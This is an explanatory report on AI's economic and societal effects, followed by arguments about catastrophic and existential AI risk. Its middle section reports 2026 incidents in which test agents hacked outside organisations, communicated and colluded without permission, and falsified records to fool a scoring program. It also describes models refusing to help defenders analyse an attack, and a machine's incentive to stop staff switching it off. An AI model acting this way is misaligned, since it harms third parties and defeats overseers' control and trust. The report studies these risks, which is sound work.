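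Layoff announcements are a poor guide to how many jobs AI has eliminated. Employers blamed AI for 1,265 job cuts in October 2026 and 20,992 in November, and IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026) notes that such counts include cuts that may never happen but leave out hiring freezes. Employers may also blame AI for cuts caused by weak sales. People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023* (2026) describes an OECD survey in which employers using AI were more than three times as likely to have added staff as to have cut staff.

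Goldman Sachs found that workers who had probably lost their jobs to AI since 2025 searched for work about a month longer than other laid-off workers and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. UA.News' *Goldman Sachs finds longer job searches after loss of AI-vulnerable jobs* reports that the bank considers these effects similar in size to those of technological change since 1979. The survey had no question about whether AI was the reason for a layoff, so the bank inferred this from each person's occupation and industry.

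Forecasts differ much more than the measurements do. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects net losses of less than 2–4% of jobs over five years. Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace about 9% of US workers, or 15 million people, over a decade, though many would find other work (IBTimes UK's *AI Labor Disruption* (2026)). Spread evenly, that is 125,000 people a month, compared with about 1.7 million whom US employers lay off or dismiss in an ordinary month. Dario Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years.

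The US unemployment rate was 4% in November 2026. Even 20% would be below the 25% that the United States reached in 1933. But unemployment in the Depression came with a collapse in production and fell as production recovered. In Amodei's scenario, companies could produce more than ever while employing fewer people, so economic growth would not necessarily bring the jobs back.

### How widely people use AI

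Surveys of AI adoption give very different figures because they count different things. The US Census Bureau finds that 25% of business establishments use AI, counting each establishment equally regardless of size. The share is above 60% in computing and publishing. The Bureau broadened its question in November 2025, so earlier figures are not directly comparable.

*Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026) reports that 52% of employees surveyed by Gallup said they used AI in their jobs in the second quarter of 2026. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in August, 32% said they used it at least a few times a week and 16% said they used it daily.

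*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people conducted for the consultancy McKinsey. Nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI for at least one business function. More than a third of respondents worked for organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion, so this figure is weak evidence about small firms.

Humlum and Vestergaard cite research showing that workers have taken up chatbots faster than any earlier technology, so in this respect AI may already be unprecedented. The effect on company profits has been much slower to appear. In McKinsey's survey, 80% of respondents said AI made them more productive, but only 37% said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as in 2025. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only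 about half that share reported that it had. Factories that replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor also gained little at first, though their owners eventually saw large gains.

### Concentration of income and power

Few companies can afford the computing power to train a frontier model. Once they have trained one, serving another customer costs little by comparison. A company with many customers can therefore charge less than a small rival and still have more money to train the next model.

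Automation could also move income from workers to owners. For example, if a firm pays $60 in wages and replaces half of its staff with AI that costs $10, it saves $30 in wages and has $20 left after paying for the AI. If the firm has strong competitors, it will have to pass much of this on to customers through lower prices; otherwise, its owners keep the money. If only one company sells AI that is good enough, that company can raise its price from $10 towards $30 and take most of the gain.

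Economic changes caused by AI could also shift political power. Governments need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, which gives ordinary people some influence even where elections are weak. A government that drew most of its revenue from a few AI companies would depend less on its citizens, as some oil-rich states already do. Countries without data centres might also depend on foreign AI suppliers for much of their office work, and a supplier's government could threaten to cut them off. People might then gradually lose influence even if AI systems remained under human control.

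A dominant AI company might supply much of the labour in law, accounting, programming and government at once, which would make its monopoly broader than Standard Oil's. Standard Oil controlled about 90% of American oil refining in the 1880s, and the Supreme Court broke it up in 1911, but it sold only one kind of product.

The evidence on concentration is mixed. In McKinsey's survey, the share of large organisations making wide use of agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while the share of smaller ones stayed at 22%. If agents prove profitable, this gap will favour companies that are already big. Yet 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy some software because it could build its own with AI, which takes business from established software companies. Chinese developers are also only months behind the American leaders, which limits what the leaders can charge. If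 AI has begun to shift income from wages to profits across whole economies, the employment studies would not show it, because they mostly count jobs.

### Investment and borrowing

AI companies are spending on a scale that could harm the economy even if AI never replaces many workers. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI-related capital spending will exceed $1 trillion worldwide in 2026. US investment in AI equipment is $697 billion higher than in 2022, an increase equal to 2.1% of US economic output (UA.News' *Банк Goldman Sachs оцінив перевищення тренду зайнятості на дата-центрах у 319 тис* (2026)). That is a very large share for a single technology, but Britain spent roughly 7% of its national income on building railways at the peak in 1847.

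The Bank of England has warned that borrowing to pay for AI adds to risks in the financial system. Lenders could lose money if AI earns less than its developers expect, and circular financing could spread the losses.

Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer that spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker's sales go up although no outside customer has paid for anything. If the developer fails, the chipmaker loses its investment and a major customer at once, and lenders to either company may also lose money. When the arrangements are also opaque, lenders cannot tell which companies are at risk, so they may stop lending to sound ones as well.

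Goldman Sachs estimates that the largest data-centre owners need about $300 billion a year in AI revenue to break even on their investments. Its chief economist, Jan Hatzius, expects the boost to growth from AI investment to peak in late 2026 or early 2027. Construction workers would feel a slowdown early. The bank estimates that data centres have raised US construction employment by 319,000 above its trend since 2022, and many of those jobs end when the buildings are complete.

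A crash in AI investment would have clear precedents in the railway mania and the dot-com bubble. It would be most likely if AI disappointed investors, whereas mass unemployment would be most likely if AI exceeded their expectations, so governments cannot assume that preparing for one prepares them for the other.

### News without visits

News sites earn money from advertisements and subscriptions, and both depend on people visiting. Traditional search engines send readers to the sites through links. An AI answer may give readers what they wanted from an article without them opening it, in which case the publisher has paid for the reporting but earns nothing from those readers.

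Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 to measure how AI summaries affect clicks. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of Google searches that produced a summary, compared with 15% of those that did not. They clicked on a source within the summary only 1% of the time. Since 18% of searches produced a summary, the difference would have reduced clicks across all searches by about 8%, and the loss would grow as summaries became more common. Some of the difference may be due to what people searched for, because summaries appear more often for certain kinds of question. Pew's figures also cover all searches, not just those about news.

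Publishers have reported larger losses. Google searches sent about a third fewer visitors to news sites in November 2025 than a year earlier, according to figures from Chartbeat, which measures web traffic, published by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism. AI summaries are a likely reason, although changes in how Google ranks sites may also have contributed.

The internet damaged newspapers by taking their advertising. Between 2008 and 2020, American newspapers cut more than half of their newsroom jobs. Gao, Lee and Murphy found in *Financing Dies in Darkness?* (2020) that when local papers closed, the borrowing costs of local governments rose by 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points, probably because nobody was watching how officials spent the money. AI could continue this decline. It would be new for the public to get its news mainly from a few AI systems while fewer and fewer reporters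 produce the information those systems depend on.

### How fast could change come?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI may change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but over decades. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They treat inventing new methods, developing useful products and adopting those products as separate steps. Researchers may invent methods quickly, but a hospital still needs time to test a product, retrain its staff, change its procedures and decide who is liable for mistakes, however capable the model is.

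The opposing view is that AI will soon do AI research itself, and that change will then come much faster than in any earlier revolution. Eth and Davidson set out the argument in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In simplified form, let *R* be all the research effort so far and let *S*, the quality of AI software, equal *R^r*. The number *r* measures how well research pays off. If AI does all the research, better software means more research, so the effort added each year is proportional to *S*. It follows that

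*growth rate of S ∝ R^(r − 1)*

If *r* is 1.5, the growth rate doubles every time total research effort quadruples, and progress keeps accelerating. If *r* is 0.5, the growth rate halves each time, because new ideas become harder to find faster than AI improves at finding them. The model also assumes that research needs only thinking, but AI researchers run large experiments, and a shortage of chips could slow them down even if *r* is above 1.

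Most of what has happened so far is consistent with both views. METR's researchers judged that development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this, since their argument is mainly about what happens after AI leaves the laboratory. Flat profits in McKinsey's survey do not refute Eth and Davidson, because AI does not yet do all the research.

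If AI software improved faster and faster while the computing power available for research stayed about the same, that would suggest that *r* is above 1 and that chips are not yet the limit. Another test would be how soon ordinary employers benefit from each new ability. US output per hour has grown by about 2% a year over the long run. If it grew by 10% a year for several years, in hospitals, building firms and government offices as well as software companies, AI would have overcome the delays that slowed electricity. If models kept improving rapidly but growth in output per hour stayed near 2 or 3%, Narayanan and Kapoor would look right about the pace, at least until AI could also reorganise those workplaces.

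## How AI could endanger humanity

Humanity could not recover from extinction or a permanent loss of control over its future, as societies have from mass unemployment and financial crashes. Neither extinction nor such a loss of control has ever happened, so the case for worrying about them rests on arguments, and some premises have much better evidence than others.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, divide the possible causes of an AI catastrophe into four:

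| Source of risk | Type of cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional | Terrorists use AI to create a new disease |
| AI race | Structural | Rival armies hand control to weapons that act too fast for people to intervene |
| Organisational risks | Accidental | A careless company lets criminals steal a dangerous model |
| Rogue AIs | Internal to the AI | A very capable system pursues a flawed goal and nobody can correct it |

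These causes can combine. A company that fears losing to a rival may cut its safety tests, which makes accidents and rogue systems more likely. Competition between armies could also lead them to replace people who might refuse to fire with automated systems. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a Soviet submarine during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, whose captain and political officer agreed to launch a nuclear torpedo. The flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be on board and talked the captain out of it. An automated system might have fired before anyone could object.

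### Catastrophic misuse

In 1995 the Aum Shinrikyo cult released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. It wanted to bring about the end of the world. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about what such a group could do with advanced AI. Their argument has four main premises, and a fifth is necessary to reach an existential catastrophe:

1. Some people want to kill on a huge scale. *Strong evidence.*
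2. Lack of skill is one of the main things stopping them. *Partial evidence.*
3. AI will give many more people the skill. *Partial evidence.*
4. Defenders could not contain the worst attacks in time. *Partial evidence, and disputed.*
5. Such an attack could kill everyone or leave the survivors unable to recover. *No direct evidence.*

Aum Shinrikyo itself supports the second premise. It had money and trained scientists, but its attempts to make biological weapons failed.

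The third premise matters because a single attacker is enough. If *n* people are able to carry out an attack and each has a probability *p* of doing so in a given year, then

*probability of at least one attack = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and equipment to create new pathogens. If each had a one in 10 million chance of attacking in a given year, the chance of at least one attack that year would be 0.3%. If AI raised the number of capable people to 3 million and nothing else changed, the chance would be 26%.

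The more research groups there are, the more likely it is that at least one will act recklessly. If 100 groups each independently have a 2% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous model is safe to publish, there is an 87% chance that at least one will publish it.

The jump from 30,000 to 3 million depends on AI replacing practical skill and access to a laboratory as well as knowledge. The evidence that AI can replace skill and access is weaker than the evidence that it can supply knowledge. In 2022, for example, an AI system for discovering medicines proposed 40,000 candidate chemical weapons within six hours, but someone would still have to make and spread one.

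For the fourth premise, Hendrycks and colleagues point to the omicron variant of COVID-19, which infected a quarter of the US population and half of Europe's within 100 days of its detection. An engineered disease that spread as fast and killed far more of its victims could overwhelm any response. To cause extinction, it would also have to reach remote islands and people in strict isolation. Hendrycks and colleagues put the Black Death's toll at 200 million people, but the survivors rebuilt. The case for misuse is therefore much stronger as a catastrophic risk than as an existential one.

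### Loss of control

A loss of control could begin with a harmless instruction. In Nick Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligent machine has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It kills people because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain useful material. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI, imagined a machine that takes over the Earth's resources to build computers for proving the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics.

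The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, identifies two ideas behind such stories. The orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very intelligent machine need not have good goals. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some subgoals, such as acquiring resources and staying switched on, are useful for almost any final goal. The argument for loss of control combines them:

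1. Developers will build AI that plans and acts much better than people do in most fields. *Partial evidence, from the trend in capabilities.*
2. Such a system could pursue a goal that its developers did not intend. *Strong evidence from weaker systems.*
3. It would usually benefit from gaining power and avoiding correction. *Partial evidence.*
4. People would fail to notice or correct it in time. *Partial evidence.*
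5. It could then kill everyone or take permanent control. *No direct evidence.*

The conclusion is very sensitive to how confident one is in each premise. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all of them are true would be 33%. At 50% each, it would be 3%.

The third premise does not require a machine to fear death or enjoy power. For example, suppose a machine earns one point for finishing its task, and there is a 10% chance that staff will switch it off first. Its expected score is 0.9 points if it leaves the switch alone and 1 point if it stops the staff from using the switch. Developers can subtract points for interference, but only when they detect it. If they would detect it half the time, the penalty must exceed 0.2 points to outweigh the 0.1 points the machine would gain.

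This assumes a machine that single-mindedly maximises a score. Critics replied for years that language models are different, because they learn to imitate human writing and have no goals of their own. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* counters that companies want agents that can finish long tasks, so they also train models on coding, hacking and games, and reward success. This training could give the models something like a goal of succeeding, even in ways that the developers never wanted.

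### The agent incidents of summer 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test included 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident, although OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

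Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents were mainly looking for information about how the test was scored. They acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside the task, but took part anyway.

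The attack did not improve the agents' scores. Most agents already had answers that the scoring program would have accepted, but they wrongly believed it would also check how they had found those answers. Agents had falsified small entries in about 7% of the records the investigators examined. They appeared to be testing ways to deceive the scoring program, and the investigators found no sign that the agents meant to deceive people.

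The investigation had important limits. The researchers relied heavily on AI agents, which made mistakes in reading the records, and did not study how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI found in its own review that attempts at complex cheating had become more common during one training run, and that the training had then rewarded them.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a contractor had left the test machines connected. The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

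- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real, then wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation.
- An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

Anthropic cautions that this was not a controlled comparison, so it is weak evidence that newer models behave better.

Google and Meta also disclosed similar incidents, which they traced to test environments mistakenly connected to the internet. By late September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have affected their systems, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. The UK's AI Security Institute also reported deceptive and harmful behaviour by OpenAI and Anthropic models in its own tests (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree*).

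### Intent or poor engineering?

Experts disagree about whether OpenAI's agents "went rogue". In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward says they did not, because they had a task and cheated to complete it. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks the term fits because the agents' behaviour was so far from what OpenAI intended, though he does not claim they developed malicious goals.

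Others blame the companies. Ciaran Martin, former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Gallagher, Manson and Robertson that many security specialists would consider Anthropic's mistake sloppy (*Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*). The computer scientist Cal Newport calls the idea of malicious intent nonsensical. He cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had used increasingly aggressive training methods in its race with Anthropic and had been warned that a hacking incident could follow. If that report is right, the Hugging Face attack involved three of the four sources of risk that Hendrycks and colleagues identify: competition, organisational failure and an AI system pursuing an unintended goal.

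Astral Codex Ten accepts that the agents were in some sense only doing what they were told, but argues that misalignment was always going to work this way, as in the thought experiment of the paperclip machine, which also follows its instructions.

Poor containment explains how the agents got out, but not why they attacked another company. The argument for loss of control requires only that an AI capably pursue an unintended goal, not that it be malicious. The OpenAI incident is good evidence that this can happen, because the agents' instructions required them to solve each task in one particular way and they worked hard to get around that requirement. The Anthropic incidents are weaker evidence, since the models had false information about where they were. Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and saw no sign of a model pursuing a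 goal of its own.

Evidence for the third premise is mixed. Some OpenAI agents stopped working on their own tasks and gained access and information useful for many purposes, as instrumental convergence predicts. But they were taking a hacking test, which may partly explain their behavior.

OpenAI also missed warnings. An internal team had noticed some of the unauthorised activity in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several missed signs. But once OpenAI understood what was happening, it stopped the tests. Neither company's incidents suggest that today's systems could have prevented people from regaining control.

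### Decisive and accumulative risk

A superintelligent machine seizing power is an example of what Kasirzadeh calls a decisive risk, an abrupt event that causes extinction or permanent decline. She contrasts this with accumulative risk, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

Her main example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. AI-driven cyberattacks then shut down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. People no longer trust official information, so governments cannot coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. This is a thought experiment and not a forecast, but it makes the premises clear:

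1. AI causes or worsens many smaller harms. *Strong evidence.*
2. These harms make one another worse. *Partial evidence, mostly from financial markets and power grids.*
3. They accumulate faster than societies can repair them. *No direct evidence.*
4. A shock could then cause a permanent global collapse. *No direct evidence.*

A small model shows how gradual damage can produce a sudden change. Suppose a society's resilience starts at its maximum of 100 points. Each year it loses 5 points but can repair up to 6% of its current resilience. At 100, it can repair 6 points, so it stays at 100. If a shock reduces its resilience to 80, it repairs only 4.8 points a year at first and still loses 5. Its resilience then declines, slowly at first and then faster, and reaches zero after about 55 years. If the shock had left it at 85, it would have recovered fully. Nobody has measured such numbers for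 a real society, and Kasirzadeh calls for simulations to test the idea.

She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become global. This supports the claim that a collapse could spread everywhere, but not the claim that it would be permanent. Connections also help societies recover, for example by letting countries share vaccines and spare parts.

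*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises a different assumption, that AI advances without interruption while people lose power. The criticism is a serious problem for the 2040 scenario, because blackouts and economic collapse would also stop chip factories and data centres. AI might do great damage in such a world, but it would probably stop improving.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a route that needs neither a hostile machine nor a collapse. The economy could grow throughout. Their argument, slightly condensed, is:

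1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. *Partial evidence.*
2. AI will replace people in most of these roles. *Not so far; forecasts differ widely.*
3. Institutions would then have less reason to serve people, who would have less power to make them do so. *Partial evidence.*
4. Losing influence in one area would weaken people's influence in others. *Partial evidence.*
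5. The loss could become permanent. *No direct evidence.*

A cup of coffee illustrates the first premise. Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas supply the coffee because they want to earn money, and customers can buy it because they earn money too. Workers have received about 60% of US economic output for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. If AI did the work, workers would lose most of this income, and businesses would have less reason to produce what ordinary people want.

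People also influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting a company. A strike achieves little if the employer can replace the strikers with software. Governments would depend less on their citizens if most of their revenue came from AI companies.

Competition would make the process hard to stop, because companies that kept people in charge could lose business. Students might stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, leaving fewer people able to do the work or check it. Companies that profited from automation could spend some of their gains lobbying against limits on it.

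Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose the economy grows from $100 to $2,000 while people's total income rises from $100 to $200. They are twice as rich but control only a tenth of the spending. This is relative disempowerment, and it might feel like prosperity. But if AI companies used the other $1,800 to bid up the price of land and energy fourfold, people's $200 would buy only half as much land and energy as $100 did before. If people could no longer afford food or housing, their disempowerment would be absolute.

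Pensioners are a counterexample to the idea that institutions serve only the people they need. Most do no paid work, yet many democracies treat them well, so voting may protect people even without economic power. But the governments of these countries still depend on millions of workers, many of them the pensioners' children, and no modern democracy has had to survive without depending on workers.

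If the argument is right, testing each AI system before release would not be enough, because the harm could occur even if every system did exactly what its owner wanted. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly concludes that much of the prevention would have to happen after release, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can still meet their needs. Kulveit and colleagues offer some proposals but say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

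### Should people hand decisions to AI?

People might also give up control deliberately. Mills (25 November 2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters often give the example of self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less if the cars prove safer than human drivers. By the same reasoning, if AI becomes better than people at preventing disasters or curing disease, insisting on human decisions could lead to avoidable deaths.

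Mills also cited earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February, Amodei said that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, though he has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions than AI would.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that the traditional arguments against autocracy apply equally to government by AI. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) explains that Amodei distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios, which published Mills' article, stood by its reporting.

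Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, had already written that society should not accept a "handover" to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that losing all control over the future in exchange for a cure for cancer would be "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. Amodei, Anthropic's chief, accused some unnamed rivals of repeating such slogans while building the same kinds of product. He also accepted that AI that builds its own successors may need limits.

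The public positions are therefore close, but Amodei's distinction is hard to apply. A self-driving car does not decide who may use the roads, but an AI system that recommends which patients to treat, which firms to lend to and which research to fund could shape a society without formally governing it. Each decision to rely on such a system might be sensible by itself, yet together these decisions could produce the outcome that Kulveit and colleagues fear. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, worries that people will eventually stop understanding finance, politics or science.

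Aligning an AI system would not fully remove this danger. *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that OpenAI's proposal for limits on superintelligence assumes humans could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system. But strict limits would mean forgoing better decisions that might have saved lives.

### Objections to the arguments

Sceptics ask how exactly AI would kill eight billion people. Stories about paperclip-making AIs leave out the difficult steps, and the 2023 statement on extinction that many AI leaders signed did not describe how it would happen. A common reply is that a beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster can expect to lose without being able to predict the winning moves. But the analogy holds only if AI has a winning move available. In chess there always is one if the opponent plays badly enough, but nobody knows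 whether intelligence alone would be enough to defeat humanity.

The objection is strongest against the claim that AI could cause extinction. Permanent disempowerment requires less, because a group that controlled the world's weapons and food supply would not have to kill everyone. Kulveit and colleagues also describe their route to disempowerment in some detail, so critics can dispute particular steps, for example by questioning whether voters would tolerate a falling share of income.

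A second objection is that even a superintelligent system would need electricity, chips and factories, and its laboratory experiments would still take time. Kasirzadeh points out that in stories of sudden takeover, nothing limits the machine's growth the way a shortage of prey limits a population of predators. A shortage of chips or power could limit that growth, and people could also disconnect the machine.

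An AI system could pay or persuade people to do physical work for it. Companies are building data centres and robots for their own reasons, so it might not have to build them itself. Physical limits would probably slow a takeover, giving people time to respond if they noticed the danger. These limits offer little protection against gradual disempowerment, because people would willingly build whatever the machines needed.

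The third objection is that defenders will have better AI too. Hugging Face used its own AI models to detect the OpenAI agents. Complicated attacks also give defenders many chances to notice them. If an attack takes ten steps and defenders have an independent 20% chance of spotting each step, they have an 89% chance of noticing the attack before it is complete.

The incidents also show why defenders cannot count on this. Two of the three organisations that Claude models broke into had not noticed before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third. Claude models refused when Hugging Face asked them to help analyse the attack on its systems, because their safeguards treated studying an attack like launching one. BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports that Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model instead. Restrictions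 meant to prevent misuse can therefore also slow down defenders.

Better defences help more against some threats than others. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers within hours, but even a quickly designed vaccine takes months to test, manufacture and distribute. Defences against a rogue system may depend on other AI systems to watch it. In the Hugging Face attack, agents from two different OpenAI models worked together, so developers cannot assume that one AI will report another.

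## Comparing the concerns by scope and urgency

A permanent loss of control over AI would harm everyone, but it may never happen. A biased hospital program harms far fewer people, but it is already doing so. People often call the first danger "long-term" and the second "near-term", then argue about which deserves more attention. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, objected that these labels mix up four different questions:

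- Capabilities: is the concern about today's AI or about much more advanced systems?
- Impacts: will the effects come soon or far in the future?
- Certainty: do researchers understand the effects well, or are they speculating?
- Extremity: does the concern cover harms of every size or mainly very large ones?

Scope and urgency are matters of degree, and one does not determine the other. Today's systems could have effects that last for generations, for example by entrenching inequality or changing what people expect to keep private. Prunkl and Whittlestone feared that researchers would neglect such effects because they fit neither the "near-term" nor the "long-term" label.

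The labels can also lead people to misread each other's arguments. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni dismissed the threat from superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Nick Bostrom's argument for taking the threat seriously did not depend on when superhuman AI would arrive. In Prunkl and Whittlestone's view, Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important the problem was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet.

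### Seven dimensions

Anyone dividing a budget needs finer distinctions, so the table compares one danger of each kind. The lead times (the time needed to prevent each harm) are rough guesses.

| | Biased health-care software | Mass unemployment | Permanent loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| People affected | Some of the patients it scores | Perhaps tens of millions of workers | Everyone, including future generations |
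| Severity for each person | Missed care, sometimes fatal | Lost income and status | Death, or no say over the future |
| Reversibility | Developers can fix the software, but not all the injuries | Usually possible, over years | None, by definition |
| Likelihood | It has happened | Disputed | Disputed |
| Strength of evidence | Audits of real systems | Early employment data and forecasts | Arguments, laboratory studies and smaller incidents |
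| Timing | Now | Years or decades away, if ever | Years or decades away, if ever |
| Lead time | Months | Years | Unknown, possibly decades |

Multiplying the number of people affected by the average severity gives the total harm but doesn't show how it is distributed. An error that costs 100 million people $10 each and a fraud that costs 1,000 people $1 million each both add up to $1 billion, but most people would think the fraud is worse.

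The likelihood of a risk is also separate from the strength of the evidence for it. Someone might put the chance of losing control of AI at 50%, the same as a coin landing heads. Another expert's opinion would not change the coin's odds, but one good argument or experiment could move the AI estimate to 10% or 90%. Research is therefore especially valuable where the stakes are high and the evidence is weak.

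The three columns are not completely separate, because existing harms could contribute to an existential catastrophe if Kasirzadeh is right about accumulative risk.

### When a later harm is more urgent

A harm is urgent if waiting to act makes it worse or harder to prevent, even if the harm is years away. Suppose attackers will start to exploit a software flaw in two years and engineers need one month to repair it. The engineers can wait 23 months without anyone getting hurt. But if a dangerous kind of AI will arrive in 12 years and governments need 15 years to negotiate a treaty and train inspectors, the governments are already three years late.

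*time to spare = time until the harm − time needed to prevent it*

A harm that is already happening is urgent because each delay adds to it. If a biased program denies care to 1,000 people a month, waiting a year to fix it harms 12,000 people. Delay in preparing for a future catastrophe may do no harm for years, until it is too late to prevent the catastrophe.

Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, applied this reasoning to global rules for AI. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton expected machines to surpass people broadly within five to 20 years. Brauner and Chan thought that even 20 years was little time to build the necessary institutions, and noted that climate policy routinely looks that far ahead. The argument holds even if an early date is uncertain. If prevention takes ten years and there is a 20% chance that the danger will arrive within ten, waiting means accepting at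 least a 20% chance of being too late.

How urgent preparation seems therefore depends on how fast someone expects AI to improve, as Prunkl and Whittlestone noted. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* shows this effect among 59 people who attended a meeting on existential risk in 2026. Respondents who expected AI to be able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy by 2032 leaned towards spending more on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected this later leaned towards spending less. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress increases the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt.

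Early work can also be wasted. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, because nobody could work productively on a problem so far off. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* describes the underlying difficulty, the Collingridge dilemma. The effects of a new technology are hard to predict, but by the time they are clear, it is often too late to change them. The paper recommends looking 5 to 15 years ahead. Governments can also start with slow tasks that would be useful in many futures, such as training inspectors, and wait to write detailed technical rules until they know more about the systems.

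### A worked comparison

Suppose a foundation has $1 billion to spend on one of two programmes. The first reduces a harm that is certain: each year, two million patients lose a tenth of a year of healthy life each to faulty AI decisions, or 200,000 healthy years in total. The programme would halve this harm for ten years, saving one million healthy years.

The second programme reduces the risk of human extinction. If eight billion people would each lose 40 years of life on average, extinction would cost people alive today 320 billion years. The expected benefit is

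*years saved = p × r × (320 billion + w × F)*

*p* is the probability of extinction without the programme, and *r* is the share of that risk the money would remove. *F* is the number of years future generations would live if there were no extinction, and *w* is the weight given to each of those years compared with a year of life for someone alive today. In the table, *F* is 32 trillion, a hundred times the number of years people alive today would lose. All these figures are invented, except the rough size of the world's population.

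| *p* | *r* | *w* | Years saved by the extinction programme | Better programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0 | 3.2 million | Extinction |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0 | 320,000 | Patients |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0 | 320,000 | Patients |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0 | 32,000 | Patients |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.1 | 352,000 | Patients |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 1 | 3.2 million | Extinction |

In the first row, preventing extinction is the better choice even though future generations are given no weight. People can therefore prioritise existential risk without accepting longtermism. If *w* is zero, the programmes are equally good when *p × r* is 1 in 320,000, so at a 1% probability of extinction, the money would have to remove about 0.03% of the risk.

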